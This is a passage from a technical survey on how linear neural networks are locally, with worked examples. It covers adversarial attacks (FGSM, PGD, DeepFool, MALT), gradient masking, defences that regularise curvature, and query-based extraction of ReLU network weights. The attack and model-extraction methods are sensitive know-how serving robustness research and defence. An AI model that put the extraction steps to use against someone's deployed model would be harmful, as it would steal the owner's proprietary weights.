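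*Neural Expansion* (2026) measured how far from an input the tangent approximation stays accurate, before and after training, in a network with two hidden layers that classified MNIST digits. For each of 50 images, the study computed the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each of the 512 units in the last hidden layer changes with each pixel. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gave perpendicular input directions, ranked by how strongly the layer responds to them. The reach in each direction is the greatest distance at which the cosine between the network's true response and the tangent's prediction stays at or above 0.95.

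| | Steepest directions | Flattest directions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.2 | about 0.4 |
| After 49 epochs | about 0.4 | about 1.2 |

These distances are safer to compare with one another than with a pixel budget, because the study rescales its directions by a factor of 56 in some experiments. Training doubled the distances in the steepest directions and tripled them in the flattest.

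In flat directions, the tangent's long reach may mean only that the activations hardly move. The cosine compares whole activation vectors, including the part that was there before the image changed. Suppose the activations start at (10, 0), the tangent predicts no change, and they actually move to (10, 3). The cosine is 0.96, so the tangent passes the test even though it missed the entire change.

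An attacker needs the steep directions, where the linear approximation holds over the shortest distance. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* similarly found networks less linear in adversarial directions than elsewhere. Still, training seems to have helped the attacker. In the steep directions, the approximation became reliable over a longer distance, and the decision boundary moved closer to the input between the first and fiftieth epochs.

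The same study found very few steep directions in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Each input has 3,072 numbers, but only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero. A random direction has only about 7% of its length within a 15-dimensional subspace, so a linearity test in random directions mostly examines directions in which the network's output barely changes.

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, offer indirect evidence from a larger network, ResNet-50. They traced the path of an attack that starts at an image and takes many small gradient steps, then projected the path to three dimensions. The paths looked almost straight, except in the version with a retina-like filter in front. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack identifies the most effective direction accurately.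 But a straight path doesn't require a constant gradient. If each step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, as FGSM does, the path stays straight as long as those signs don't change, even if the entries change in size. A projection to three dimensions can also hide bends.

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, studied the four most linear networks in the recent measurements. These networks stand in for a slow physics simulation rather than classifying images. Each takes 102 numbers describing the conditions in a heat exchanger and predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. The relative linearisation error stayed below 0.08 in all four when inputs changed by one standard deviation, a large change compared with the budgets in attacks on photographs. The strength of this result depends on whether they divided the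 error by the change in the output or by the whole output. If the output changed by only a tenth, an error of 8% of the whole output would be most of the change.

Even on the stronger reading, the result is weak evidence about image classifiers. The heat exchanger runs within a narrow range, with an inlet velocity between 4 and 5 metres per second, and the physics itself may be close to linear over that range. An image classifier has to draw boundaries between categories, and it takes in far more than 102 numbers.

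Figures for large image models are scarcer. *Neural Expansion* includes vision transformers in its other experiments but measured how far the tangent approximation holds only in the small digit network. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* measured local linearity on ImageNet and mainly found that robustly trained models are much more linear than standard ones.

### Measurements inside language models

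Studies of text transformers usually change the internal activations instead of the input. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) adds a vector to the activations at a chosen layer and position, increases its size step by step, and records one number from the output. It measures two errors. The first is the linear approximation's error divided by the predicted change. The second is how much the effect of two changes made together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

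The second error can be large even when the first is zero. The product ab, the kind of operation a SwiGLU unit performs, is linear in a and b separately. At a = b = 1, raising either one alone by 0.1 adds exactly 0.1, but raising both adds 0.21, which is 5% more than the sum of the separate effects. Raising both by 1 adds 3 instead of 2. An attack under the max norm changes every input at once, so linear responses to one input at a time don't guarantee that the tangent will predict the attack's effect.

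*Transformer Field Theory* found that both errors stay small within a limited range and grow beyond it. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) found the same pattern for shifts to individual neurons in language models. The output probabilities responded roughly linearly, but less so when the shifts were larger or several neurons moved together. Larger models were more linear in this sense, which the study attributes to each neuron having less influence.

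*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a modified Jacobian reproduces the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models for a given text, with an error about a millionth of the output's variation. The modification treats certain parts of the network as constants while computing the gradient. The paper calls this local linearity, but the match is at a single input, so it doesn't measure how well a linear approximation holds around that input.

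The function x² shows the difference between freezing part of a function at an input and taking the tangent there. Holding one of the two factors constant at 3 gives the linear map 3x, while the tangent at x = 3 is 6x − 9. Both give the correct value of 9 at x = 3. At x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61, the frozen map gives 9.3 and the tangent gives 9.6, so the frozen map is less accurate near the input.

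The study also found that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output. This isn't evidence against local linearity either, because the same is true of the affine function x + 5, whose slope times x is x.

### Why a poor tangent can still guide an attack

The change in a network's output can be written exactly in terms of gradients, without assuming that the network is nearly linear. If an attacker adds η to the input x, then

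f(x + η) − f(x) = η · ḡ

where ḡ is the average of the gradient over all the points on the line from x to x + η. This holds for smooth networks and for piecewise linear ones. On the line through the small network, the average gradient is

½·(2, 2) + ⅙·(−1, 2) + ⅓·(−3, 0) = (−1/6, 4/3)

and its dot product with the step (2, −5) is −7, the true change in f. The starting gradient, (2, 2), has the wrong sign in one of its two entries and still predicts −6.

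FGSM uses the signs of the starting gradient, but its effect depends on the average gradient over the step, so the attack works to the extent that their signs agree. Suppose that all n entries of the average gradient have the same size m, and that the starting gradient has the right sign for a fraction p of them. Each right sign adds εm and each wrong sign subtracts εm, so the total effect is (2p − 1)εmn. With 60% of the signs right, the effect is a fifth of what it would be if all were right.

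A fifth is still a lot in high dimensions, where the full effect on a 224 × 224 colour image is about 388 times that of random noise. The table shows how many times the typical effect of random noise remains at different levels of agreement:

| Signs right | Share of full effect | MNIST digit | CIFAR-10 image | 224 × 224 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 28 | 55 | 388 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 14 | 28 | 194 |
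| 60% | 0.2 | 5.6 | 11 | 78 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 39 |

The entries of real gradients vary in size, which tends to help the attacker because wrong signs are more likely where the entries are small and matter less. If the entries of both gradients follow bell curves, 60% agreement in sign corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. The attack then keeps 31% of its full effect, or about 96 times the effect of noise on the photograph.

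A single gradient step can therefore work even when the network is far from affine around an image. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient can change a great deal from piece to piece, but the step still works if those changes mostly cancel or lie at right angles to the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for some of this in 2014, when they wrote that an adversarial direction "need only have positive dot product with the gradient", as long as the perturbation budget is large enough. Attacks that transfer between models depend on the same tolerance, since their direction comes from another network's gradient.

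Sotoudeh and Thakur's work on a different problem provides some evidence for the argument. *Integrated gradients* calculates how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. It multiplies the difference between an image and a reference image, here all black, by the average gradient along the line between them. The contributions add up to the total change in the output. People usually estimate the average by sampling points along the line, adding more until the contributions add up to roughly the right total. ExactLine computes the average exactly, because the gradient is constant within each piece of the line. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the usual estimates differed from the exact contributions by 24% to 45%. An estimate of the average gradient can therefore be quite wrong about individual pixels and still give nearly the right change in output.

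The exact calculation also shows that most individual pieces matter little. In the largest network, the line crossed about 14,000 pieces, but gradients at an average of 223 evenly spaced points were enough to estimate the contributions to within 5%, excluding cases that needed more than 1,000 points. Either neighbouring pieces have similar slopes or their differences average out. However, this line is far longer than the step an attack takes, and the experiment tests the average of many gradients, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point.

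The 60% is an assumption for illustration, and the argument doesn't show that a given attack will succeed, because the remaining effect must still exceed the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 and the budget is 8/255. If the absolute weights sum to 500, a fifth of the full effect is 3.1, so the label still flips, and getting about 56% of the signs right would be enough. If they sum to 100, a perfect gradient lowers the margin by 3.1 and succeeds, while one with 60% of the signs right lowers it by 0.6 and fails. The accuracy of the linear approximation therefore matters little when the full effect is much larger than the margin, but can decide the outcome when it is only slightly larger.

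## Repeated gradient steps, and defences that change a network's curvature

An attacker whose single gradient step fails can take a shorter step, recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat. The linear approximation then has to be accurate only over each short step, rather than over the whole perturbation budget. Such attacks work on networks far too curved for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to work on, so researchers can use them to test the linear explanation. If near-linearity made networks vulnerable, more curved networks should be safer. Defenders have tried making networks more curved and making them more linear, and the more linear networks are the ones that have withstood repeated steps.

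### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α. If δ is the change so far, each round replaces it with

clip(δ + α·sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)))

where clip cuts every entry back to the range from −ε to ε, which keeps the change within a max-norm budget. The attack uses the gradient at the changed input x + δ, so it can correct its course as the network bends.

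Repeated steps can still get stuck, as the small network with two hidden units shows. In this example, the input is (1, 1), where f is 4, a rival class has a fixed score of −1, and the max-norm budget is 3. FGSM lowers both inputs by 3 to (−2, −2), where both units are off and f is 0, so the label doesn't change. Steps of 1.5 also fail, because the first one reaches (−0.5, −0.5), where the gradient is zero. But the attacker can also start from (3, 0), which is within the budget. Two steps of 1.5 then lead to (4, −2), where f is −2, below the rival's score, so the label changes. Attackers therefore usually run PGD from several random starting points.

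Finding the most damaging permitted change is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A failed attack therefore does not prove that a network is safe. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, test networks with 50 steps from each of 10 random starts, which takes about 500 times as much computation as FGSM.

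### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the most damaging change within a fixed budget. If a classifier decides by the sign of an affine score f, the smallest Euclidean change that reaches the boundary f = 0 is

r = −f(x)·∇f / ‖∇f‖²

If the score is 3 and its gradient is (1, 2, 2), the gradient's squared length is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so r is −(3/9)·(1, 2, 2) = (−1/3, −2/3, −2/3). This change has length 1 and lowers the score by 1/3 + 4/3 + 4/3 = 3, which puts the input exactly on the boundary. No shorter change is enough, because a change of length L lowers this score by at most 3L. Under the max norm, the attacker would lower every input by 3/5, since the gradient's entries sum to 5.

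For a network, DeepFool takes the step that would reach the boundary if the score followed its tangent exactly, then repeats this from each new point until the label changes. Suppose the score in the example actually falls as 3 − 3s + s²/2, where s is the distance moved. After the first step, s is 1 and the score is 0.5 instead of 0. The slope there is −2, so the second step has length 0.25 and brings the score to 0.03. Further steps would approach the true boundary, at s = 1.268, without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total change by 1.02, which here takes s from 1.25 to 1.275, just past the boundary.

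They report that DeepFool typically needs fewer than three steps. It would need only one on an affine classifier, so this suggests that the tangent approximates the network fairly well on the way to the boundary. The step count is only a rough measure of this, since two steps were enough in the example even though the first tangent underestimated the distance by a fifth.

The table gives the average length of the change divided by the length of the image, and the computing time per image. L-BFGS is the slow search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

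| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

The comparison with FGSM exaggerates what repeated linearisation achieves. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, which suits the max norm but makes the change larger than necessary under the Euclidean norm. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the attacks under the max norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's changes were only about two to three times smaller. FGSM also had to use one perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, whereas DeepFool adjusts the size to each image. Still, on some datasets FGSM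 failed on some images even with a very large perturbation, which could not happen if the margins were exactly affine.

### Choosing which wrong class to aim for

When a classifier has many classes, the attacker can choose which boundary to cross. The wrong class with the highest score isn't always the easiest target. Suppose that wrong class A trails the right class by 2 points, and that the difference between the gradients of their scores has length 1. Wrong class B trails by 5 points, but its gradient difference has length 10. If the scores are affine, the boundary with A is at a distance of 2 and the boundary with B is at a distance of 0.5, so the attacker should aim for B.

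DeepFool repeats this calculation at every step. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* does it once, at the original image, and relies on the ranking staying roughly right all the way to the boundary. Its attack, MALT, takes the 100 classes with the highest scores and divides each one's score gap to the predicted class by the length of the gradient difference. It then runs APGD, a version of PGD, against the nine classes with the smallest results. This can succeed with classes that an attack on the nine highest-scoring rivals would never try. On two ImageNet photographs, MALT changed the labels to the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

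The study compared MALT with AutoAttack, the standard robustness test, which combines four attacks. A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD without a target class | 100 | 100 |
| APGD against the nine highest-scoring rivals | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, a search for small changes, against the same nine | 1,827 | 900 |
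| Square, which uses no gradients | 5,000 | 0 |
| AutoAttack in total | 7,827 | 1,900 |
| MALT | 900 | 1,000 |

On nine defended networks for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. On eight of the nine networks, it also succeeded on a few more images, at most 7 in 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 3 in 5,000 for ImageNet. It ran about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet.

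Almost all the time saved comes from leaving out FAB and Square. The linear estimate adds 100 backward passes, but it made the omitted attacks unnecessary on these networks. The ranking can work even if the tangent is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't change the order of the classes much. In fact, the rule comes from a result about Euclidean distance, while the tests used max-norm budgets, for which the sum of the absolute entries would be the natural divisor.

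MALT's success is good evidence about robustly trained networks like these nine, but weaker evidence about ordinary ones, which tend to be less linear.

### Gradient masking

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any adversarial examples. This is gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation. Take the linear score from earlier whose absolute weights sum to 500, with a margin of 2 and a budget of 8/255, and replace each input x by

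x + 0.0001·sin(500,000x)

This ripple changes the score by at most 0.05, so the worst attack still lowers the margin by more than 15. But the slope of the new expression is 1 + 50·cos(500,000x), which swings between −49 and 51, so FGSM now gets only about 50.6% of the signs right and lowers the margin by at most 0.3. The network is about as vulnerable as before, but it looks safe when tested with FGSM.

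An attacker can avoid the ripple by using the gradient of a similar network that lacks it. The attacker can also compare outputs at points further apart, since moving an input by 0.03 changes the ripple's value by at most 0.0002. Both methods follow the function's overall trend rather than the ripple.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in 2018 that obfuscated gradients give "a false sense of security", and showed how to circumvent defences that rely on them. One example on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, is a CIFAR-10 network that uses an activation function called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The function's output jumps whenever the set of k largest values changes, so the network is far from locally linear. AutoAttack left the network with 18.5% accuracy, and adding 30 restarts of Square, the attack that uses no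 gradients, reduced this to 7.4%.

Another entry added a block that solves a differential equation to an existing robust network. The combined network's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but it fell to 64.20% when testers added attacks computed on the original network. This suggests that the combined network's own gradients were a poor guide for attacks, since the original network's gradients worked better. The original network scores 66.56% without the block.

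These cases show that curvature can hide vulnerability without reducing it. The defences added fine or abrupt variation but left the overall trend of the function steep, so other kinds of curvature might still help. By contrast, the response of the 2014 radial basis function network faded to nothing away from familiar inputs.

### When training against one step collapses

Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally. Adversarial training makes adversarial examples against the current network and adjusts the weights to classify them correctly. This is slow with PGD because every update needs several extra backward passes. FGSM needs only one, but accuracy under PGD can then suddenly drop to zero during training, a failure that *Fast is better than free* (Wong et al., 2020) named *catastrophic overfitting*.

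Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They also measured *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. All three measures changed abruptly around the 23rd pass through the training data:

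| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The network appeared twice as robust when tested with FGSM alone. This is also a reason for caution about the 2014 result that adversarial training cut a maxout network's error under FGSM to 17.9%. That test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it can't rule out a collapse.

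Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the one point that FGSM finds. It can do this by making the network less sensitive in every direction, or by curving the loss so that the gradient no longer points toward a damaging change. Early in training the loss is nearly linear, so FGSM finds damaging changes and the network gains real robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this near-linearity by gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an input and at a random point near it. They prove that the alignment is at least 0.5 in a wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights, and they measured 0.85 in a deep network at the start of training.

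Even a convolutional network with one layer and four filters collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced this to a single filter that had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small random differences between neighbouring pixels. On a clean image, most of the units that use this filter are off, but slight noise switches nearly half of them on. If 20 of 1,000 equally weighted units are active on the clean image, 500 are active after adding noise, and 10 are active both times, the cosine between the two gradients is 10/√(20 × 500) = 0.1. Setting the filter to zero raised the measured alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, however, they couldn't identify particular filters as the cause.

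Wong and co-authors started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget, which they thought exposed the network to more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler reason why this worked. After clipping, the total change is shorter, on average about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255 rather than the full 8/255, and the tangent is more accurate over shorter distances. When training was stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with steps of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for full steps. In a separate test, variety did not improve accuracy. PGD training that used only the corners of the permitted region, where every pixel moves by the full budget, gave 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

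The random start only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

Training with more steps usually prevents the collapse. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one or two PGD steps and got 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, with a worst linearisation error γ of around 10. With four, eight or sixteen steps, accuracy was about 46% and γ around 0.1. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network with two steps at the same budget, using a different training schedule. On ImageNet they saw no collapse even with plain FGSM at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

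### Defences that make networks more linear

If masked gradients come from curvature, a defender can penalise the curvature directly. Qin and colleagues start from a bound that holds for every permitted change δ:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ

The loss can rise by at most the amount the tangent predicts plus γ, the worst linearisation error. For example, if the loss is 0.2, the tangent predicts a rise of at most 0.3, and γ is 0.1, the loss can't exceed 0.6. The right class then has a probability of at least e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, so the label can't change. This isn't a proof of safety, because Qin and colleagues estimate γ by a gradient search that may miss the worst point.

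Their method, *local linearity regularisation*, adds both terms on the right of the bound to the training loss. It has to search for the point where the tangent is most wrong, but it needs few steps to do so. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, they compared it with adversarial training:

| | Local linearity regularisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps per update | 2 | 30 |
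| Training time on 128 TPU cores | 7 hours | 36 hours |
| Accuracy on clean images | 72.7% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 47.0% | 39.7% |

These accuracies come from 1,000 test images, and the advantage disappeared at a budget of 16/255, where both methods kept only about 6% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, switching from a weak attack to a strong one lowered the more linear network's accuracy by 2.2 points and an adversarially trained network's by 5.6, possibly because some of the latter's apparent robustness came from masking.

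*Curvature regularisation*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors, came from the observation that adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss. They found that the curvature was highest along the gradient, and they penalised it there to get a similar effect with less computation. Qin and colleagues tested their own implementation of the method on CIFAR-10. It reached 45.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training and 52.8% for local linearity regularisation.

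*GradAlign*, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds 1 minus the gradient alignment to the loss during FGSM training. It compares gradients at only two points, so it needs no repeated search, but differentiating a gradient makes training take about three times as long as plain FGSM. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets up to 32/255 or during 200 passes through the data. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) has the same aim, but penalises the linearisation error itself and scales the step size.

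Ordinary adversarial training also makes networks more linear, although its objective has no term for linearity. With their line-cutting method, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that lines of the same length crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks than in normally trained ones. The effect was stronger with DiffAI, which bounds the network's output over a whole region of inputs during training, than with PGD training. The number of pieces along the FGSM direction also became closer to the number along a random direction, with the median ratio falling from 1.36 to 1.22 with PGD training and to 0.98 with DiffAI.

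Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer linear pieces makes a network robust or the reverse. Robustness probably causes at least part of the linearity. If hidden units respond less to a given change in the input, fewer of them switch on or off. Also, a score that hardly changes anywhere within the budget is close to a constant function, which is affine.

### Why a more linear network can be safer

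The 2014 explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues was mainly about the linearity of a network's scores, whereas these defences make its loss more linear. A loss that is both low and linear has to be nearly flat, because a cross-entropy loss can't be negative. If the loss is 0.1 and exactly linear over the whole budget, no allowed change can raise it by more than 0.1, since the opposite change would then lower it below zero. This helps explain why Qin and colleagues got 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10 from a network trained with the linearity penalty alone.

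The penalty affects even exactly linear scores, such as the two with weight sums of 50 and 500. With two classes, a margin of 2 and a budget of 8/255, the loss's worst linearisation error is about 0.19 for the smaller weights and 11.7 for the larger ones. Penalising this error would therefore push the network towards smaller weights.

GradAlign doesn't have this effect, because it measures only the direction of the gradient. Its value is the same for both linear scores, so on its own it wouldn't protect the vulnerable one. The FGSM training that runs alongside it protects the network by making it less sensitive, and GradAlign keeps FGSM accurate enough for that training to work.

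A network is protected when its margin is large compared with the margin's gradient. None of these studies compares the two directly, but the failure of strong attacks on a nearly linear network implies it. Suppose that no change within 8/255 can remove a margin of 2, and that the tangent's estimate of the fall in the margin is off by at most 0.3. The estimated fall is then at most 2.3, so the absolute entries of the margin's gradient sum to at most about 73, compared with 500 for the vulnerable linear score.

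A small gradient at the image is dependable protection when the network is nearly linear, because it limits how much any permitted change can affect the output. In a strongly curved network, the gradient can be much larger a short distance from the image, so a small value there guarantees little. Near-linearity also helps defenders during training, because one or two gradient steps are enough to find damaging examples.

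These results count against greater curvature as a general remedy, although a nearly linear network with a steep gradient remains easy to attack.

### How robust the best networks are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. In April 2026, RobustBench listed these results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
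|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| FGSM training with a random start (2020) | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| FGSM training with GradAlign (2020) | 79.84% | 43.93% |
| Local linearity regularisation (2019) | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| Best on the leaderboard (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks differ in size and training data, so the table isn't a fair comparison of methods. The best network is a very wide residual network trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is only about one percentage point below that of the undefended network, but an attacker can still change its answer on a fifth of the test images.

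Harder tasks leave a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. The top entry for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy under MALT, compared with 42.67% under AutoAttack. The most robust ImageNet network in the MALT study had 79.18% clean accuracy and 59.84% robust accuracy at the smaller budget of 4/255.

All the robust accuracy figures are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. Another CIFAR-10 network had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place. Testers then replaced part of its gradient with a smoother approximation, and its robust accuracy fell to 73.10%.

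## Recovering a ReLU network's weights from its answers

An attacker who can only query a ReLU network can sometimes recover its weights. The network is exactly affine within each linear region, and at the boundary between two regions its gradient jumps by an amount that depends on the weights of one hidden unit. Model extraction relies on this exact piecewise linearity and on the attacker being able to find the boundaries. Unlike gradient attacks, it doesn't need the tangent to stay accurate over a perturbation budget.

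Companies keep weights secret because training is expensive, and because anyone with the weights can compute input gradients and use them to build adversarial examples. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treat the weights as the secret key of a cipher that the attacker can run on any chosen message. They assume that the attacker knows the number and sizes of the layers, can input any list of numbers, and sees the network's raw score in 64-bit precision.

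### One kink in the small network

The small network from the first section, f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − 3·ReLU(x1 − 2), illustrates the method. Suppose the attacker queries it along the line from (1, 1) to (4, 1). f is 4 at both ends, but its slope along the line is 2 at the start and −1 at the end. Because the slopes differ, at least one hidden unit must switch on or off in between.

If exactly one unit switches, f follows 4 + 2t from the left and 7 − t from the right, where t is the distance from (1, 1). These lines meet at t = 1, where both equal 6. A query at (2, 1) returns 6, so the attacker has found the kink. Any other answer would mean the line contains several kinks, and the attacker would split it and search each part.

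Next, the attacker measures the gradient on each side of the kink. It is (2, 2) on the left and (−1, 2) on the right, a difference of (−3, 0). Every other unit is in the same state on both sides, so its contribution cancels. The difference is therefore the switching unit's weight vector, (1, 0), multiplied by its output weight, −3. The unit's input must be zero at the kink, (2, 1), so with a weight vector of (1, 0) its constant must be −2.

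The attacker sees only the product (−3, 0) and can't tell how it divides between the two layers. The attacker doesn't need to know, because −3·ReLU(x1 − 2) and −1·ReLU(3x1 − 6) are the same function.

The jump in slope does not reveal the sign of the expression inside the ReLU. Both −3·ReLU(x1 − 2) and −3·ReLU(2 − x1) produce the same jump at the same place, but the first is zero to the left of the boundary and the second is zero to the right. The attacker can tell them apart by moving from (2, 1) in both directions along (1, −1), which leaves x1 + x2 unchanged and so affects only this unit. The output is 3 at (3, 0) but still 6 at (1, 2), as it was at (2, 1). The unit is therefore zero on the left, and the expression with x1 − 2 is correct.

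The same method recovers the other hidden unit from the boundary x1 + x2 = 0. The output is then an affine function of two known quantities, h1 and h2, so three more queries are enough to find its weights.

### Moving to deeper layers

The boundary of a first-layer unit is flat and runs through the whole input space, but boundaries in deeper layers bend. Suppose the small network had a second hidden layer containing the unit ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1). Where x1 < 2, h2 is zero, so this unit switches along the line x1 + x2 = 1, and the gradient jump points along (1, 1). Where x1 > 2, the unit switches along x2 = −1, and the jump points along (0, 1).

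Carlini and colleagues use this difference to identify the first layer's kinks. They treat every kink as if it came from the first layer, compute a weight vector for each, and keep the vectors that recur. This test can fail if the sample is poor. If every sampled kink lay to the left of x1 = 2, the second-layer unit would give the same vector each time and look like a first-layer unit.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute h1 and h2 for any input. The bent boundary becomes the straight line h1 − h2 = 1 when plotted in terms of h1 and h2, so the attacker can treat the second layer as the new first layer.

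Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can't choose their inputs freely. To the left of x1 = 2, h2 is zero, so the attacker can't learn the unit's weight on h2 from kinks there. In larger networks, about half of the previous layer's units are off at a typical kink, so each kink yields only part of a weight vector. The attacker has to combine overlapping parts to get the whole vector.

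Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about one in a million in the first layer became about one in ten thousand in the second, which was enough to make recovery of the third layer fail. To fix this, they calculate where a recovered unit should switch, search nearby for the real kink, and correct the weights to match. This reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

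Signs become much harder to find. In the small network, the attacker could change one hidden unit's input while keeping the other's fixed. In a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, if half of the first layer's units are off, small changes to the network's input can change the second layer's inputs in at most 128 independent directions. That is too few to change one unit's input while keeping the other 255 fixed.

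### From exponential to polynomial time

For networks where the attacker can't isolate a unit in this way, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer. The number of queries stayed manageable, but the computing time doubled with each additional unit. They could therefore extract a wide network only if it had a single hidden layer, and deeper ones only if the layers were narrow.

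Their largest network had 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and one output, with about 100,000 parameters. Extracting it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on any input in the range they considered. An earlier attack on a network of the same shape used 1.2 million queries, but its copy's output could be off by as much as 34. A deeper network, with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units and about 4,000 parameters, took about 370,000 queries.

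*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the exponential search. Its main technique, the *neuron wiggle*, starts at a kink and moves the network's input slightly in the direction that most changes the target unit's input. The change passes through to the output on the side where the unit is on, but the ReLU blocks it on the other side. The unit is therefore more likely to be on where the output changes more.

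A single wiggle can give the wrong answer. At (2, 1) in the small network, moving x1 up by 0.1 lowers f by 0.1, while moving it down by 0.1 lowers f by 0.2. The larger change is on the side where the target unit is off, because the other hidden unit also responds and partly cancels the target's effect when x1 increases. At (2, −3), where the other unit is off, the same test gives the correct answer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore combined results from about 200 points for each unit. The last hidden layer needed a different method, because a unit with a small output weight there barely affects the output however much its input changes.

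The new methods found all 2,048 signs in a CIFAR-10 network in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Trying every combination of signs would have meant testing 2^256, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities per layer. The test covered only sign recovery, which had been the bottleneck, and not the extraction of all the parameters from start to finish.

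### When the network returns only a label

Carlini and colleagues expected their attack to fail if the network returned only its chosen label, because the attacker would have no score from which to measure a slope. Later attacks use the shape of the decision boundary instead.

Suppose the small network's output f is the score for one class, and a rival class has a fixed score of 3, so the label changes where f = 3. This decision boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1.5 for x1 < 2 and the line x2 = (x1 − 3)/2 for x1 > 2. The attacker can trace both lines by finding where the label changes. They meet at an angle at (2, −0.5), so a hidden unit must switch there.

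Labels reveal the direction of the gradient on each side of the bend but not its length, so the attacker can't subtract one gradient from the other. The bend gives only one point on the hidden unit's boundary, so the attacker needs another bend caused by the same unit to find the rest, for example where the decision boundary with a third class crosses x1 = 2. Two suitable bends are normally enough to determine a first-layer boundary in higher dimensions too.

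Chen and co-authors published the first attack of this kind in 2024, but recovering the signs took exponential time. Later that year, Carlini and different co-authors proposed a method they said needed only polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute this for deep networks in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*.

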